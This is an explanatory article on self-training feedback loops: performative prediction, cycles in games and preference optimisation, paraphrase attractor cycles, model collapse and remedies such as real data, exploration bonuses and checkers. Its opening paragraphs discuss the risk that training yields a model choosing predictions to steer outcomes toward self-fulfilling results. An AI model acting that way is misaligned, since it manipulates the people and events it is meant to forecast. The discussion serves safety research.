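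This difference between matching outcomes and influencing them matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The blog post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes ordinary pretraining on human text as "consequence-blind". The text existed before the model, so the model's predictions could not change it. Pretraining therefore doesn't reward a model for steering events towards predictable outcomes. Two models that assign the same probabilities to the text have the same loss, even if one would steer events this way once people used it.

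Self-training removes this separation, because the predictions in one round help determine the data for the next. Training changes a prediction when the data contradict it and keeps it when they agree, but the prediction may have caused that agreement by influencing the data. Over many rounds, the loop can therefore settle on a self-fulfilling prediction, even if nobody wants that result and the model does no planning. In the bank-run example, the data eventually confirm a forecast of either 10% or 90%, depending on the first forecast.

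A stronger worry is that training could produce a model that chooses its predictions for their effects. Treutlein and Hudson's results are evidence against this for supervised training on recorded outcomes, since the gradient gives no credit for influencing the outcome. A policy gradient that uses the score as a reward does give such credit, because the score already includes the report's effect on the outcome. A search over training settings that keeps the run with the highest total score does too. Similarly, a developer who chose among saved models by each model's loss on its own text would favour collapsed ones.

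The theorems fall well short of showing that this will happen in language models. They concern a single probability or distribution and a response f that never changes, while a language model makes many predictions that share weights. They identify where a loop can settle, but not whether harmful fixed points attract more starting states than harmless ones. Treutlein and Hudson and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* both acknowledge that a model may also behave differently in new situations from what its training rewarded. The latter says it is unclear, in theory or in practice, how training on model-generated text changes the training goal, and it reports no experiment that tests this.

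Treutlein and Hudson still prefer forecasters trained with a stop-gradient to ones that maximise their score by influencing the outcome. Stop-gradient forecasters report what they expect to happen, and which fixed point they reach depends on the starting point and training procedure rather than on a search for the highest score. But Treutlein and Hudson note that a fixed point can have bad consequences, and they consider it safest to ask only for predictions about things the forecaster cannot influence.

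## Where cycles come from and where they have been observed

Rewarding a model when its samples agree does not cause cycles, at least on average and with small steps, because every change in the model raises the chance that two of its samples match. A cycle needs something that counteracts the model's current behavior, and the simplest example is a forecast that makes itself false.

### Self-defeating predictions

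Suppose an app forecasts the probability of a traffic jam on a mountain road. If the forecast is below one half, drivers take the road and always jam it. Otherwise they stay away, and there is never a jam. So no forecast is accurate.

If the developer refits the model on the latest outcome, a first forecast of 0.3 leads to forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Any other starting forecast leads to the same alternation after one round, so this alternation is a limit cycle, unlike the one in the straight-line number map.

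If the developer refits on the average of all past outcomes instead, the forecasts are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on. After n outcomes, the forecast is within 1/(2n) of one half. The road still jams about every other day, so the forecast is right on average but doesn't help predict which days the road will jam.

If the forecast moves only a tenth of the way to each new outcome, it still ends up in a small cycle, alternating between 0.474 and 0.526. Smaller steps narrow the cycle but never remove it, because the drivers' response jumps when the forecast crosses one half.

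Real drivers would respond more gradually. Suppose the probability of a jam is 1/(1 + exp(8(p − ½))), where p is the forecast. A forecast of one half is now accurate, but the slope there is −2, so full refits move the forecast away from one half until it alternates between about 0.02 and 0.98. The slope at each of those points is about −0.17, so the slope over two rounds is about 0.03 and the cycle is stable. If each refit instead moves the forecast only halfway to the resulting probability, the slope at one half becomes −0.5 and the forecast settles there.

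### Two learners with opposed goals

The drivers in this example follow a fixed rule. If the opposing side also learns, smaller steps may not help. Let one learner control a number x and another control y. The first tries to increase the product xy and the second tries to decrease it. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, then

x′ = x + ηy

y′ = y − ηx

The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Squaring and adding the two equations shows that each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and by about 64% in 100 steps. The point (x, y) also turns by 5.7 degrees per step, so it spirals outwards, and its distance grows by 37% per full turn. Reducing η to 0.01 lowers the growth per turn to about 3%, but the point still spirals outwards because the Jacobian's eigenvalues, 1 ± iη, have magnitude above 1 for every step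 size η.

The spiral arises because each learner reacts to where the other one was before the step. In an extragradient step, both learners make a trial step, work out the gradient at the trial point, then return to where they started and use that gradient. This gives

x′ = x + η(y − ηx)

y′ = y − η(x + ηy)

The additional terms, −η²x and −η²y, pull both numbers towards zero. At η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 39% in 100 steps.

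The learners can also take turns, so that the second reacts to the new value of x. The quantity x² + y² + ηxy then stays constant, and the point moves around a fixed ellipse. The point keeps going around in all of these cases, but a disturbance affects them differently.

| Motion | Effect of a small push outwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral orbit | the loop stays on the larger orbit | the learners take turns |
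| Outward spiral | the distance keeps growing, with or without the push | the learners step at the same time |
| Limit cycle | the loop returns to its old orbit | the learners step at the same time, then multiply x and y by 1 − 0.005r² |

In the last row, r is the current distance from equilibrium. The shrinking is weak near equilibrium and strong far from it, so the orbit settles at a distance of about 1 whether it starts closer or farther away.

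### Averages that settle and averages that do not

When players use fictitious play in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the averages of their past actions converge, but the players can keep switching actions, just as the outcomes on the mountain road keep switching.

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley gave an example of a game where the averages never settle. Two players each choose one of three actions arranged in a circle. The first player earns 1 for matching the second, and the second earns 1 for being one step ahead of the first. If the second player is two steps ahead, both earn nothing, so their interests are not completely opposed. At the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. Under fictitious play, they go round the circle in runs of repeated actions, and each run is eventually about 47% longer than the one before. Because the latest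 runs always make up a large part of the history, each action's share of a player's past choices keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

Smoother learning rules can cycle even in zero-sum games. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras analyse players who add up what each action would have earned so far and favour the actions with high totals. A penalty keeps the players from putting all their probability on the leading action. Replicator dynamics is a special case. They prove that if some equilibrium gives every action positive probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often.

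The proof uses differences between the players' payoff totals. A set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves through the space of these differences, so it cannot shrink to a single point. A second quantity stays constant along each path, which keeps the paths bounded. The players' average regret still falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, so regret can be low even when learning has not settled.

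The theorem assumes continuous time. As *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) summarises, replicator dynamics in continuous time stays at a constant KL divergence from an equilibrium that uses every action, but moves away from that equilibrium when it runs in rounds. The same difference appears for the two opposed learners between infinitely small steps and steps of 0.1.

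### Chaos among forecasters

Several forecasters who influence the same outcome can destabilise it, even if each forecaster's predictions would settle if it were the only one. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, give the example of hedge funds that predict a price and move it by trading on their predictions. In their model, each forecaster predicts an outcome from several features, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. The outcome moves against the predictions, in proportion to each forecaster's influence.

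In each round, a forecaster multiplies every weight by exp(−η × its gradient) and rescales. Suppose that there are two independent features of equal scale, that the stable weights are one half each, and that all forecasters start with the same weights. The slope at the stable point is then

1 − η(1 + L)

where L is the total influence of all forecasters. This is the rule for partial steps in the number map, with a = −L. At η = 0.1, a single forecaster with an influence of 2 has a slope of 0.7 and settles. Ten such forecasters have a slope of −1.1, and their weights end up alternating between about 31% and 69%.

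Piliouras and Yu prove that small enough steps always lead to the stable point. But for any fixed step size, a large enough total influence can produce chaos, even with only two features. Chaos here means there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. A single forecaster with enough influence can also produce it. These results are for linear regression and require a large influence, so they show what can happen in performative prediction in principle rather than how a language model would behave.

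### Preferences that run in a circle

In self-play training, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge compares them, and the developer trains the model towards the responses the judge prefers. Training has a clear direction if the judge's preferences rank all responses from best to worst, but some sets of preferences allow no such ranking.

Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent this cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A.

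Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use a theorem that splits any such set of preferences into a ranking and a cyclic part. For example, let the log-odds of winning be 1 for A against B, 1 for B against C, and 0.4 for C against A. Averaging each answer's log-odds against all three answers, counting 0 for the answer against itself, gives scores of 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. These scores give the ranking. Subtracting their differences from the original log-odds leaves the cyclic part, which is 0.8 for A against B, for B against C, and for C against A.

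To see what training does with a pure circle, return to the three raters. Let A's win rate against the model's current samples be w, with a tie counting as half a win. A full update with the current model as the reference multiplies A's probability by exp(w/β) and rescales, where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. The win rate of A is

w = ½ + (p(B) − p(C))/6

and the same formula holds for B and C after moving one step round the circle. The table shows a run with β = 1/12 and exact probabilities instead of samples.

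| After round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 17% | 30% | 53% |
| 5 | 11% | 77% | 12% |
| 8 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 13 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 98.2% |

The lead passes from A to C for two rounds, then to B for three, back to A for four, and to C again for five. The model spirals outwards.

The model moves outward at every step size. The product of the three probabilities is highest at an even split. Before rescaling, an update multiplies this product by exp(3/(2β)), because the three win rates always add up to 3/2. Rescaling then divides it by Z³, where Z is the sum of the three updated values. Since the model wins half of its comparisons with itself, Z is at least exp(1/(2β)), and it is larger whenever the win rates differ. The product therefore falls in every round unless the split is even. With very small steps, the fall becomes negligible and the model follows a neutral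 orbit.

A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor will see steady progress. The model after round 11 wins 56% of comparisons against the model after round 10, but only 42% against the model after round 5.

Finite samples can end this cycle. After round 11, B has a probability of only 0.06%, so a batch of 100 samples will miss it 94% of the time. If B never appears, training can't reinforce it for beating C, and C beats everything that remains. The loop then collapses onto C. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a related weakness. When a model explores only through its own updates, the difficulty of learning can grow exponentially with 1/β. The paper proposes a method that explores deliberately.

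### Training towards an equilibrium

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model toward an equilibrium rather than toward the best answer. At the equilibrium, the model wins at least half of its comparisons against every other model. For the three raters, this model gives each answer with probability one third.

Averaging over rounds is one way to reach an equilibrium. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) explains this for Direct Nash Optimization, whose exact version uses the same kind of update as the example above. The guarantee that it converges to an equilibrium applies to a mixture of the models from all rounds. To use the mixture, a developer would have to save every model and pick one at random for each response. In practice, developers keep a single model, which the guarantee does not cover.

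Other methods aim to make the final model itself converge, for example by changing the game. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, describes a common version that penalises each player for moving away from a fixed reference model. The penalty pulls the players back towards the reference. With β = 5/6, the distance from an even split grows by about 0.7% per round near the centre. If each round also moves the log-probabilities 1% of the way back to a reference with equal probabilities, the distance shrinks by 0.3% instead. With the much larger steps in the table, no such pull would be enough. If the reference favours some answers, the final model is no longer an exact equilibrium of the original game.

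Optimistic multiplicative weights avoids this distortion by using a forecast of the next payoff. The forecast is twice the latest win rate minus the previous one, which assumes that the last change will repeat. For the two opposed learners at η = 0.1, the corresponding rule shrinks the distance by about 40% in 100 steps, almost the same as extragradient, and needs only one new gradient per step. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that under this method the final model converges geometrically after an initial phase if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. That condition is hard for a language model to meet, because an answer that loses to all others has probability zero at every equilibrium. In their analysis, answers with tiny probabilities can recover by growing exponentially.

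Huang and colleagues change the game during training. They start mainly with the ranking part of the preferences and add the circular part later, so that the model first learns to avoid clearly worse answers.

Tsai and colleagues tested the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization on two language models. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several responses per prompt, and GPT-4o scored them along with its own response. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of responses with very different scores. After correcting for length, the rate at which GPT-4o preferred the model's responses to its own rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. These are single runs, and GPT-4o was used for both training and evaluation, which may have inflated the gains.

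Each round also reused some comparisons from earlier rounds. In a separate set of runs, leaving these out lowered the final rate by 6 to 10 percentage points. Older comparisons might dampen a cycle, as averaging does in the small games, but they also give the model more data.

The rising scores do not show whether language models cycle in this kind of training. Three rounds cover less than half a turn of the circle, even with the large steps in the example, and a comparison with one fixed opponent can miss a loss to an earlier version of the same model. A better test would run for many rounds and compare every saved model with every other. If later models beat their immediate predecessors but lose to much earlier ones, training is cycling.

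### Two-step cycles with frozen weights

The clearest observations of cycles in language models come from experiments that repeatedly feed a model's output back in as input, without changing the weights. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. At a temperature of 0.6, each new version was more similar to the version from two rounds earlier than to the version it paraphrased.

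They scored this by counting the character edits needed to turn a version into the one from two rounds earlier. A score of 1 means the two are identical. Among the models they tested, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A high score alone doesn't prove a cycle, because a text that stopped changing would also score 1. Their comparison of all pairs of rounds is better evidence, because it shows the odd rounds forming one group of similar texts and the even rounds another.

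Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) describe a simple cycle in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. Qwen2.5-7B rephrased "We begin with a prologue" as "We start with a prologue", then changed "start" back to "begin", and continued to alternate. They ran such chains for 50 rounds. With greedy decoding, most soon reached a fixed point or a short cycle. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 delayed exact repeats, and whole paragraphs rarely repeated, although individual sentences within them did.

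Under greedy decoding, each input has one output, and there are only finitely many sentences below a given length, so the chain must eventually return to a sentence it has already produced. The experiments show how soon this happens and how short the cycles are.

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* tested repeated revision by having GPT-5.5 improve the abstracts of 50 research papers for ten rounds each. At a temperature of 0, the first revision changed about 6% of the text on average, and the last changed 0.03%. Every abstract went through at least one round without any change, after 2.6 rounds on average, yet 8% of them still changed in the final round. The decoding therefore cannot have been fully deterministic, because if the same input always gave the same output, a text that went through one round unchanged would never change again. At the default temperature, 44% of the abstracts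 changed in the final round, but the changes were small.

Models that talk to copies of themselves can also fall into repetition. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes conversations of 30 turns with five different opening prompts. Two copies of GPT-5.2 that started with rock climbing ended up repeating the same lines about how gyms grade their routes, and other models spent many turns saying goodbye.

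The post also compares saved versions of OLMo, an open model, from different stages of its training. After 6,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, the conversations from all five opening prompts became word-for-word loops. They were more varied after later training with DPO. The post calls the loops two-cycles, but in the example it prints, each speaker repeats exactly what the other has just said, so the text is at a fixed point. The comparison is informal, since it uses only five conversations per version and relies on a reader's judgement of what counts as a loop.

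### How much of the cycle comes from the procedure

These loops depend on the instructions as well as on the model. A model asked to edit a text can return it unchanged if it needs no improvement. A paraphrase, however, is supposed to differ from the text it is given, which rules out a fixed point, and going back to the previous version is an easy way to comply. Wang and colleagues similarly attribute the cycles to tasks that a model can undo. They found similar alternation when models repeatedly polished texts or translated them back and forth.

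One variation of the experiment strongly supports this. When the prompt also included the previous version and required a text different from both that and the current one, the cycle grew from two steps to three. The prompt still allowed the version from three rounds earlier, and the model returned to it.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, argues that experiments that repeatedly feed a language model its own predictions measure the procedure and the model together. His procedure arranges tokens in a ring and repeatedly replaces each one with the model's prediction from its neighbours. Below a temperature of about 0.44, the ring froze, with most places holding a line break. The change was sharp enough to look like a physical phase transition.

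For four months, Vera Zúñiga mistook effects of the procedure for properties of the models. Adding a single start-of-text marker reduced the most common token's share of the ring from 74% to 24% in the same model. Two models built to fill in missing words, for which this procedure is a natural task, did not freeze at any temperature.

He proposes changing the model while keeping the procedure fixed, then doing the reverse, to find out which one a measurement depends on. Some of his measurements depended on the model. In Pythia-410M, for example, changing one token had no consistent effect on the rest of the ring early in training, but after about 500 steps the change began to spread.

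For paraphrasing, this test suggests that the cycle's length comes mainly from the procedure. Wang and colleagues still found two-step cycles when they switched randomly between four prompts or alternated between four models, but the cycle grew longer when they showed the model one additional earlier version of the text. The strength of the alternation and the phrases involved differed between models, so both probably depend on the model as well.

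### From cycling text to cycling training

A model's text can cycle while its training stays at a fixed point. Suppose a model always rephrases "begin" as "start" and "start" as "begin", so the text alternates forever when the model rephrases its own output. If the developer trains the model on these pairs of inputs and outputs, the training changes nothing, because the model already predicts every output with certainty. The same is true of an n-gram model that writes periodic text.

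If the developer instead trains the model only on the outputs, half of the training sentences contain "begin" and half contain "start", so the refit model gives each word a probability of one half in that position. In later rounds of plain sampling, these probabilities drift randomly until the model produces only one of the words. The same frozen cycle can therefore lead to no change or to collapse, depending on how the developer builds the training set.

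Training itself can cycle only if its target changes when the model does. A developer could cause this by rewarding answers that differ from those of the previous round's model. If there were two possible answers and each round fully refit the model to the rewarded one, the model would output "begin" after one round, "start" after the next, and then "begin" again. Rewarding answers that differ from those of the last two models would require a third answer and produce a cycle of three rounds. This is the training equivalent of the paraphrasing instruction, and it would be easy to test on a small language model. The test seems worthwhile given the frozen-weight experiments, but its result can't be predicted from them, because shared weights and partial steps could dampen the cycle or make it grow.

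## What keeps a loop from collapsing: real data, exploration and outside checks

A model repeatedly refit on its own plain samples eventually produces only a single token, and low temperatures and majority votes speed this up. Developers can counteract this with three methods, each of which addresses a different fault: mixing in real data, adding an exploration term that keeps the answers varied, or checking the answers against something other than the model's own preferences.

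### Mixing real data into each round

Suppose again that only A and B can follow a context, and that A's share in real text is 0.6. In each round, the developer samples 100 tokens from the model and refits it to a mixture, in which these tokens have a weight of 0.9 and a large set of real text has a weight of 0.1. If r is the weight of the real text, q is A's share in it and p is the model's current probability of A, the expected new probability is

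(1 − r)p + rq

The fixed point is q and, as with any fixed reference in the mixture, the slope is 1 − r. This pull towards q competes with the errors that sampling adds in each round, and the two balance when the variance V of A's probability satisfies

V = (1 − r)²[V + (q(1 − q) − V)/M]

where M is the number of sampled tokens. With r = 0.1 and M = 100, V is 0.0098. A's probability therefore keeps fluctuating around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.10, however long the loop runs. With 10,000 sampled tokens per round, the standard deviation falls to 0.01. With only 1% real text and 100 sampled tokens, it is 0.28, so the model spends much of its time close to certainty.

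Real text also brings back lost tokens. With r = 0.1, A's probability can't fall below 0.06, or B's below 0.04. But in contexts that don't occur in the real text, the model still drifts as if there were no real data.

Real data are less effective against sharpening. If the developer samples very large batches at a temperature of 0.8, making 10% of the training text real stops A's probability from reaching 1, but the probability settles at a stable value of about 0.92 instead of the correct 0.6. With 30% real text, the stable value is about 0.70, which is still too high.

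### A stability theorem for generative models

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove a similar result for models with many parameters. In their loop, each round trains the latest model on all the original real data plus λ synthetic examples per real one. The best model that the architecture can represent is a fixed point. They prove that it is stable if

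λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the best model's distribution and the real one, α measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at the best model, and L measures how fast the curvature of the log-likelihood changes with the data. If the architecture can represent the real distribution exactly, ε is zero and the condition is that less than a third of the training data is synthetic.

The theorem's proof bounds the Jacobian of one round. For ε = 0, the bound is λ/(1 − λ), which reaches 1 at λ = 1/2. The slope in the two-token loop is λ/(1 + λ), which is below 1 for any λ, so the condition is stricter than necessary in that case. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) extends the proof to any synthetic fraction, provided ε is below α/L.

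Both results are local, so they apply only if the first model is already good. The theorem also assumes unlimited samples. Bertrand and colleagues show that with finite samples the model stays near the fixed point with high probability, much as A's probability stays near 0.6.

The experiments tested the loop on image models, not language models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a diffusion model stayed stable even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. On a set of faces, the same kind of model was stable only when λ was below about 0.5. Every model trained only on synthetic images got steadily worse.

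### Replacing or accumulating data

If a developer keeps all the old data and adds synthetic data each round, the original real data stays in the pool but makes up a shrinking share of it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is enough to prevent collapse. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In each round, they generated a synthetic set as large as the original and trained a new model from scratch. The loss on test stories rose when the new set replaced the old data, and stayed level or fell when they added the new set to the pool.

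The accumulating models also trained on more text, which could have explained the difference. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on purely synthetic sets that grew as fast as the pool. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of text could not fully explain the benefit of keeping the real stories.

Accumulation was less successful with autoencoders that generated faces. Their test error still rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

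*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a regression setting, even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the model. This finding is much more pessimistic than the TinyStories result but doesn't contradict it, because the two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing from round to round, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean one that stops shrinking as the data set grows.

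Other papers disagree about what to measure. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* argues for studying single runs, since a developer trains one model and not an average of many. *Position* (2025) emphasises how long collapse takes. It considers total collapse almost no threat at present if the simple model of the loop is taken at face value, because larger samples delay it.

The most recent analysis, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026), covers a pool that also receives fresh real data. Nobody labels which samples are real, as when a developer collects text from the web. Turgeman and Tirer study a bell curve, in one or more dimensions, that is refitted to the whole pool each round.

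The main result follows from tracking the error of the mean. Suppose the pool has N samples and its mean is off by δ. A new batch of n samples, of which a fraction r is real, has an average error of (1 − r)δ. Adding it to the pool changes the expected error to

δ(1 − rn/(N + n))

After many rounds, δ shrinks in proportion to 1/Nʳ, so its square shrinks in proportion to 1/N²ʳ. Sampling noise adds a squared error proportional to 1/N, and whichever term shrinks more slowly sets the overall rate. If more than half of each new batch is real, the error therefore shrinks at the same rate as it would with real data alone. With 10% real data, halving the squared error takes 32 times as many samples, and with 1% it takes about 10¹⁵ times as many.

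The estimate still converges to the truth for any fixed real share r above zero, and even if the share falls towards zero slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a share that falls like 1/ln t, where t is the round number, is slow enough, but one that falls like 1/√t is not. If no fresh real data arrive, the squared error of the mean stays between its initial value and twice that value.

The source of the synthetic data probably explains why Turgeman and Tirer's loop converges for any fixed r, even though 1% synthetic data can stop progress in other settings. If 1% of the samples always come from a source that is off by d, the average stays off by 0.01d however many samples there are. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the source is the current model, so its error shrinks along with the pool's.

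Convergence can still be too slow to help in practice. With a million samples and new batches that are 90% to 95% synthetic, discarding the synthetic samples would improve accuracy as much as multiplying the useful samples by about 1,000. Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, and its images improved on the first round's whenever the batches included fresh real images. With a small share of real images, however, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

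### Smoothing towards equal probabilities

Real data can correct a wrong preference because they contain information the model lacks, whereas exploration adds no such information. Hwang and Hwang use "exploration" to mean any term in the reward or loss that keeps probability spread over many answers, and they calculate how strong such a term has to be.

In their simplest case, the model earns a reward for agreement, and an extra term in the loss pulls it towards giving all n answers equal probability. If c is the strength of the pull, the logit of answer i changes in proportion to

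pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

where S is again the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose all the answers are nearly equally likely, but one has a small lead ε, so that its probability is 1/n + ε. S is still almost exactly 1/n, so the reward raises this logit by about ε/n and the pull lowers it by cε. The lead disappears if c is above 1/n and grows if c is below it.

A collapsed model needs a stronger pull. Suppose one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. Setting the change in the leader's logit to zero gives

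c = M(1 − M) · n/(n − 1)

The product M(1 − M) is at most 1/4, so no such state exists if c is above n/(4(n − 1)). For ten answers, the two thresholds are 0.10 and about 0.28.

| Strength c, with ten answers | Stable states |
|---|---|
| below 0.10 | one answer leads, with a probability above 90% |
| 0.10 to 0.28 | one answer leads, with 50% to 90%, or all are equally likely |
| above 0.28 | all ten answers are equally likely |

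In the middle range, the outcome depends on the leader's starting share. If the other nine answers start out equal, then at c = 0.2 a leader that starts above 23.5% grows to 76.5%, while one that starts lower falls back to 10%. Preventing collapse therefore takes a smaller c early on. It takes 0.14 when the leader has 15%, 0.23 when it has 30%, and 0.28 when it has half or more.

Above the upper threshold, the model assigns equal probability to every answer. Smoothing strong enough to undo any collapse therefore also removes whatever the model had learned about the question.

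The thresholds also depend on the reward. With majority votes among 16 samples, they rise to 0.36 and 0.77. Hwang and Hwang checked the upper threshold for the agreement reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered 64 questions with ten options each. For groups of 16, the predicted threshold is 0.243. When they slowly strengthened the pull on a collapsed model, it stopped favouring one letter at or very close to that value in all four runs.

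### Where a bonus enters the update

A bonus for rare answers can keep the model producing alternatives without making all answers equally likely. If an answer occurs k times in a group of G samples, each copy's reward increases by b·ln(G/k), where b sets the size of the bonus.

A developer can add the bonus before or after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the order affects how large b has to be. In a group of eight samples from a model close to collapse, seven might give the leading answer and one a different answer. The vote gives each of the seven a reward of 1 and the eighth a reward of 0. The bonus is 2.08b for the rare answer and 0.13b for each copy of the leading answer, a difference of 1.95b.

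If the developer adds the bonus before the division, the rare answer scores higher when 1.95b exceeds 1, so b must be above 0.514. The division then scales the reward and the bonus equally, so it cannot change which answer scores higher. For a group of size G, the threshold for b is 1/ln(G − 1).

If the developer adds the bonus after dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, the division has already enlarged the gap between rewards. Seven ones and a zero have a standard deviation of 0.33, so a gap of 1 becomes 3.02, and b must be above 1.55. An evenly split group has a standard deviation of 0.5, which only doubles the gap. A model that still gives varied answers therefore needs a smaller bonus, above about 1.38 for free-form answers.

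A KL penalty or an entropy term in the loss also bypasses the division. Its effective strength changes as the model becomes more certain, even if the coefficient stays fixed.

### A test on mathematics problems

Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus in test-time reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500. They chose the problems so that the model's most frequent answer was initially wrong on half of them. Each vote used eight samples, and training lasted 200 steps.

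A problem counted as collapsed if one answer made up at least 95% of its samples. Problems where one answer was already dominant at the start were left out. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the remaining problems had collapsed by the end. With b = 0.6 and the bonus applied before the division, at most 2% had collapsed in any of six runs. With the same b but the bonus applied after the division, 62% to 77% had collapsed. In runs with other values of b, the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus applied before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one applied after it, consistent with the predictions.

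The bonus preserved correct answers but made a single answer less reliable.

| Measure | Before training | Trained without bonus | Trained with bonus before the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample is correct (pass@1) | 0.354 | 0.481 | 0.365 |
| At least one of 32 is correct (pass@32) | not given | 0.561 | 0.710 |
| A separate scoring model picks one of 32 | 0.603 | 0.526 | 0.569 |

The last row matters most to a developer who wants to use the extra variety. With the scoring model, training with the bonus did better than ordinary training, but the untrained model did better than both. On these problems, exploration only limited how much training narrowed the range of answers. The experiment used a single model family and a selection of problems on which voting did not improve the majority answers, so the trade-off may differ for other models and problems.

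### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

Suppose a wrong answer has probability 40% and the correct one 30%. For the correct answer to overtake, the two probabilities would first have to become equal. An update that treats all answers alike gives equal logits equal changes, so the two answers would then stay tied. In smooth average dynamics, they cannot reach the tie in finite time, because two different starting points cannot lead to the same state. This kind of exploration can therefore bring the answers closer but never reverse their order.

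The argument covers smoothing towards equal probabilities, entropy terms and the bonus for rare answers. It doesn't cover sampling noise or shared weights, which can both change the order of the answers in practice. But neither favours an answer because it is correct, so a developer who wants to favour correct answers needs a signal that depends on the answer's content.

### Selecting text by quality or by what is common

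Riis proves a theorem about such signals for n-gram models that publish text into a shared corpus and learn from it again. The models can look L tokens further ahead than their usual context when deciding what to publish. Riis distinguishes descriptive publication, where the models publish text that reflects the statistics of the existing corpus, from normative publication, where a rule rewards quality, correctness or novelty.

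Suppose a corpus consists of the texts 000, 011, 101 and 110 in equal shares, so the last token is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. A bigram model predicts each token only from the one before it, and 0 and 1 follow each token equally often. The model therefore generates all eight possible texts with equal probability, and half of them break the rule. If the developer publishes everything, the rule disappears from the corpus after one round and never returns, but if a checker rejects the texts that break the rule, the corpus keeps its original four texts.

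Riis proves that under descriptive publication, every fixed point is a corpus that the short-context model could have generated by itself, so looking ahead makes no difference there. Under normative publication, if the rule requires structure that the short-context model cannot produce, the corpus keeps some of that structure at the fixed point. Riis measures this remaining structure by the KL divergence between the corpus and the model's own text. The divergence is at most L log₂ s bits, where s is the number of different tokens, because each of the L extra tokens can carry at most log₂ s bits. In the example, L is 1, s is 2, and the divergence is exactly 1 bit.

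The bigram model never learns the rule, however many rounds the loop runs. The structure survives in the corpus only because the checker keeps rejecting half of the texts. A model with a longer context could learn the rule from the same corpus, so the benefit of checking depends on the model as well as the checker.

The theorem's result for normative publication covers gradual rules, under which near misses keep some weight. Riis does not claim that it holds for every strict filter. Selection can also remove useful variety. In the Conan Doyle corpus, looking ahead to avoid dead ends made the text more repetitive. A corpus of finished proofs may leave out the failed attempts from which a model could learn how to search for a proof.

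### Checkers that make mistakes

For some tasks, a program can check answers far more easily than a model can find them. One example from He and colleagues is an integral, which a program can verify numerically at several points. They argue that such checks can support much longer training than internal rewards can, because a compiler or a proof checker does not get worse as the model changes.

Checkers used in practice still make errors. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), language models that act as judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while programs with rigid rules often reject correct ones written in an unexpected form. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds that accepting a correct final answer can also be an error, if the developer wanted valid reasoning and the model reached the answer through a mistake.

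If errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong, one number determines the direction of training:

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives replicator dynamics for this case. For a single correct answer with probability p, they reduce to

dp/dt = Jp(1 − p)

With J above zero, p rises to 1 from any starting value above zero. With J = 0, p drifts with no average push in either direction. With J below zero, the wrong answers take over. A checker that accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.5, so p still rises to 1 but takes twice as long as with a perfect checker. The paper reports that training on programming tasks with artificial errors changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

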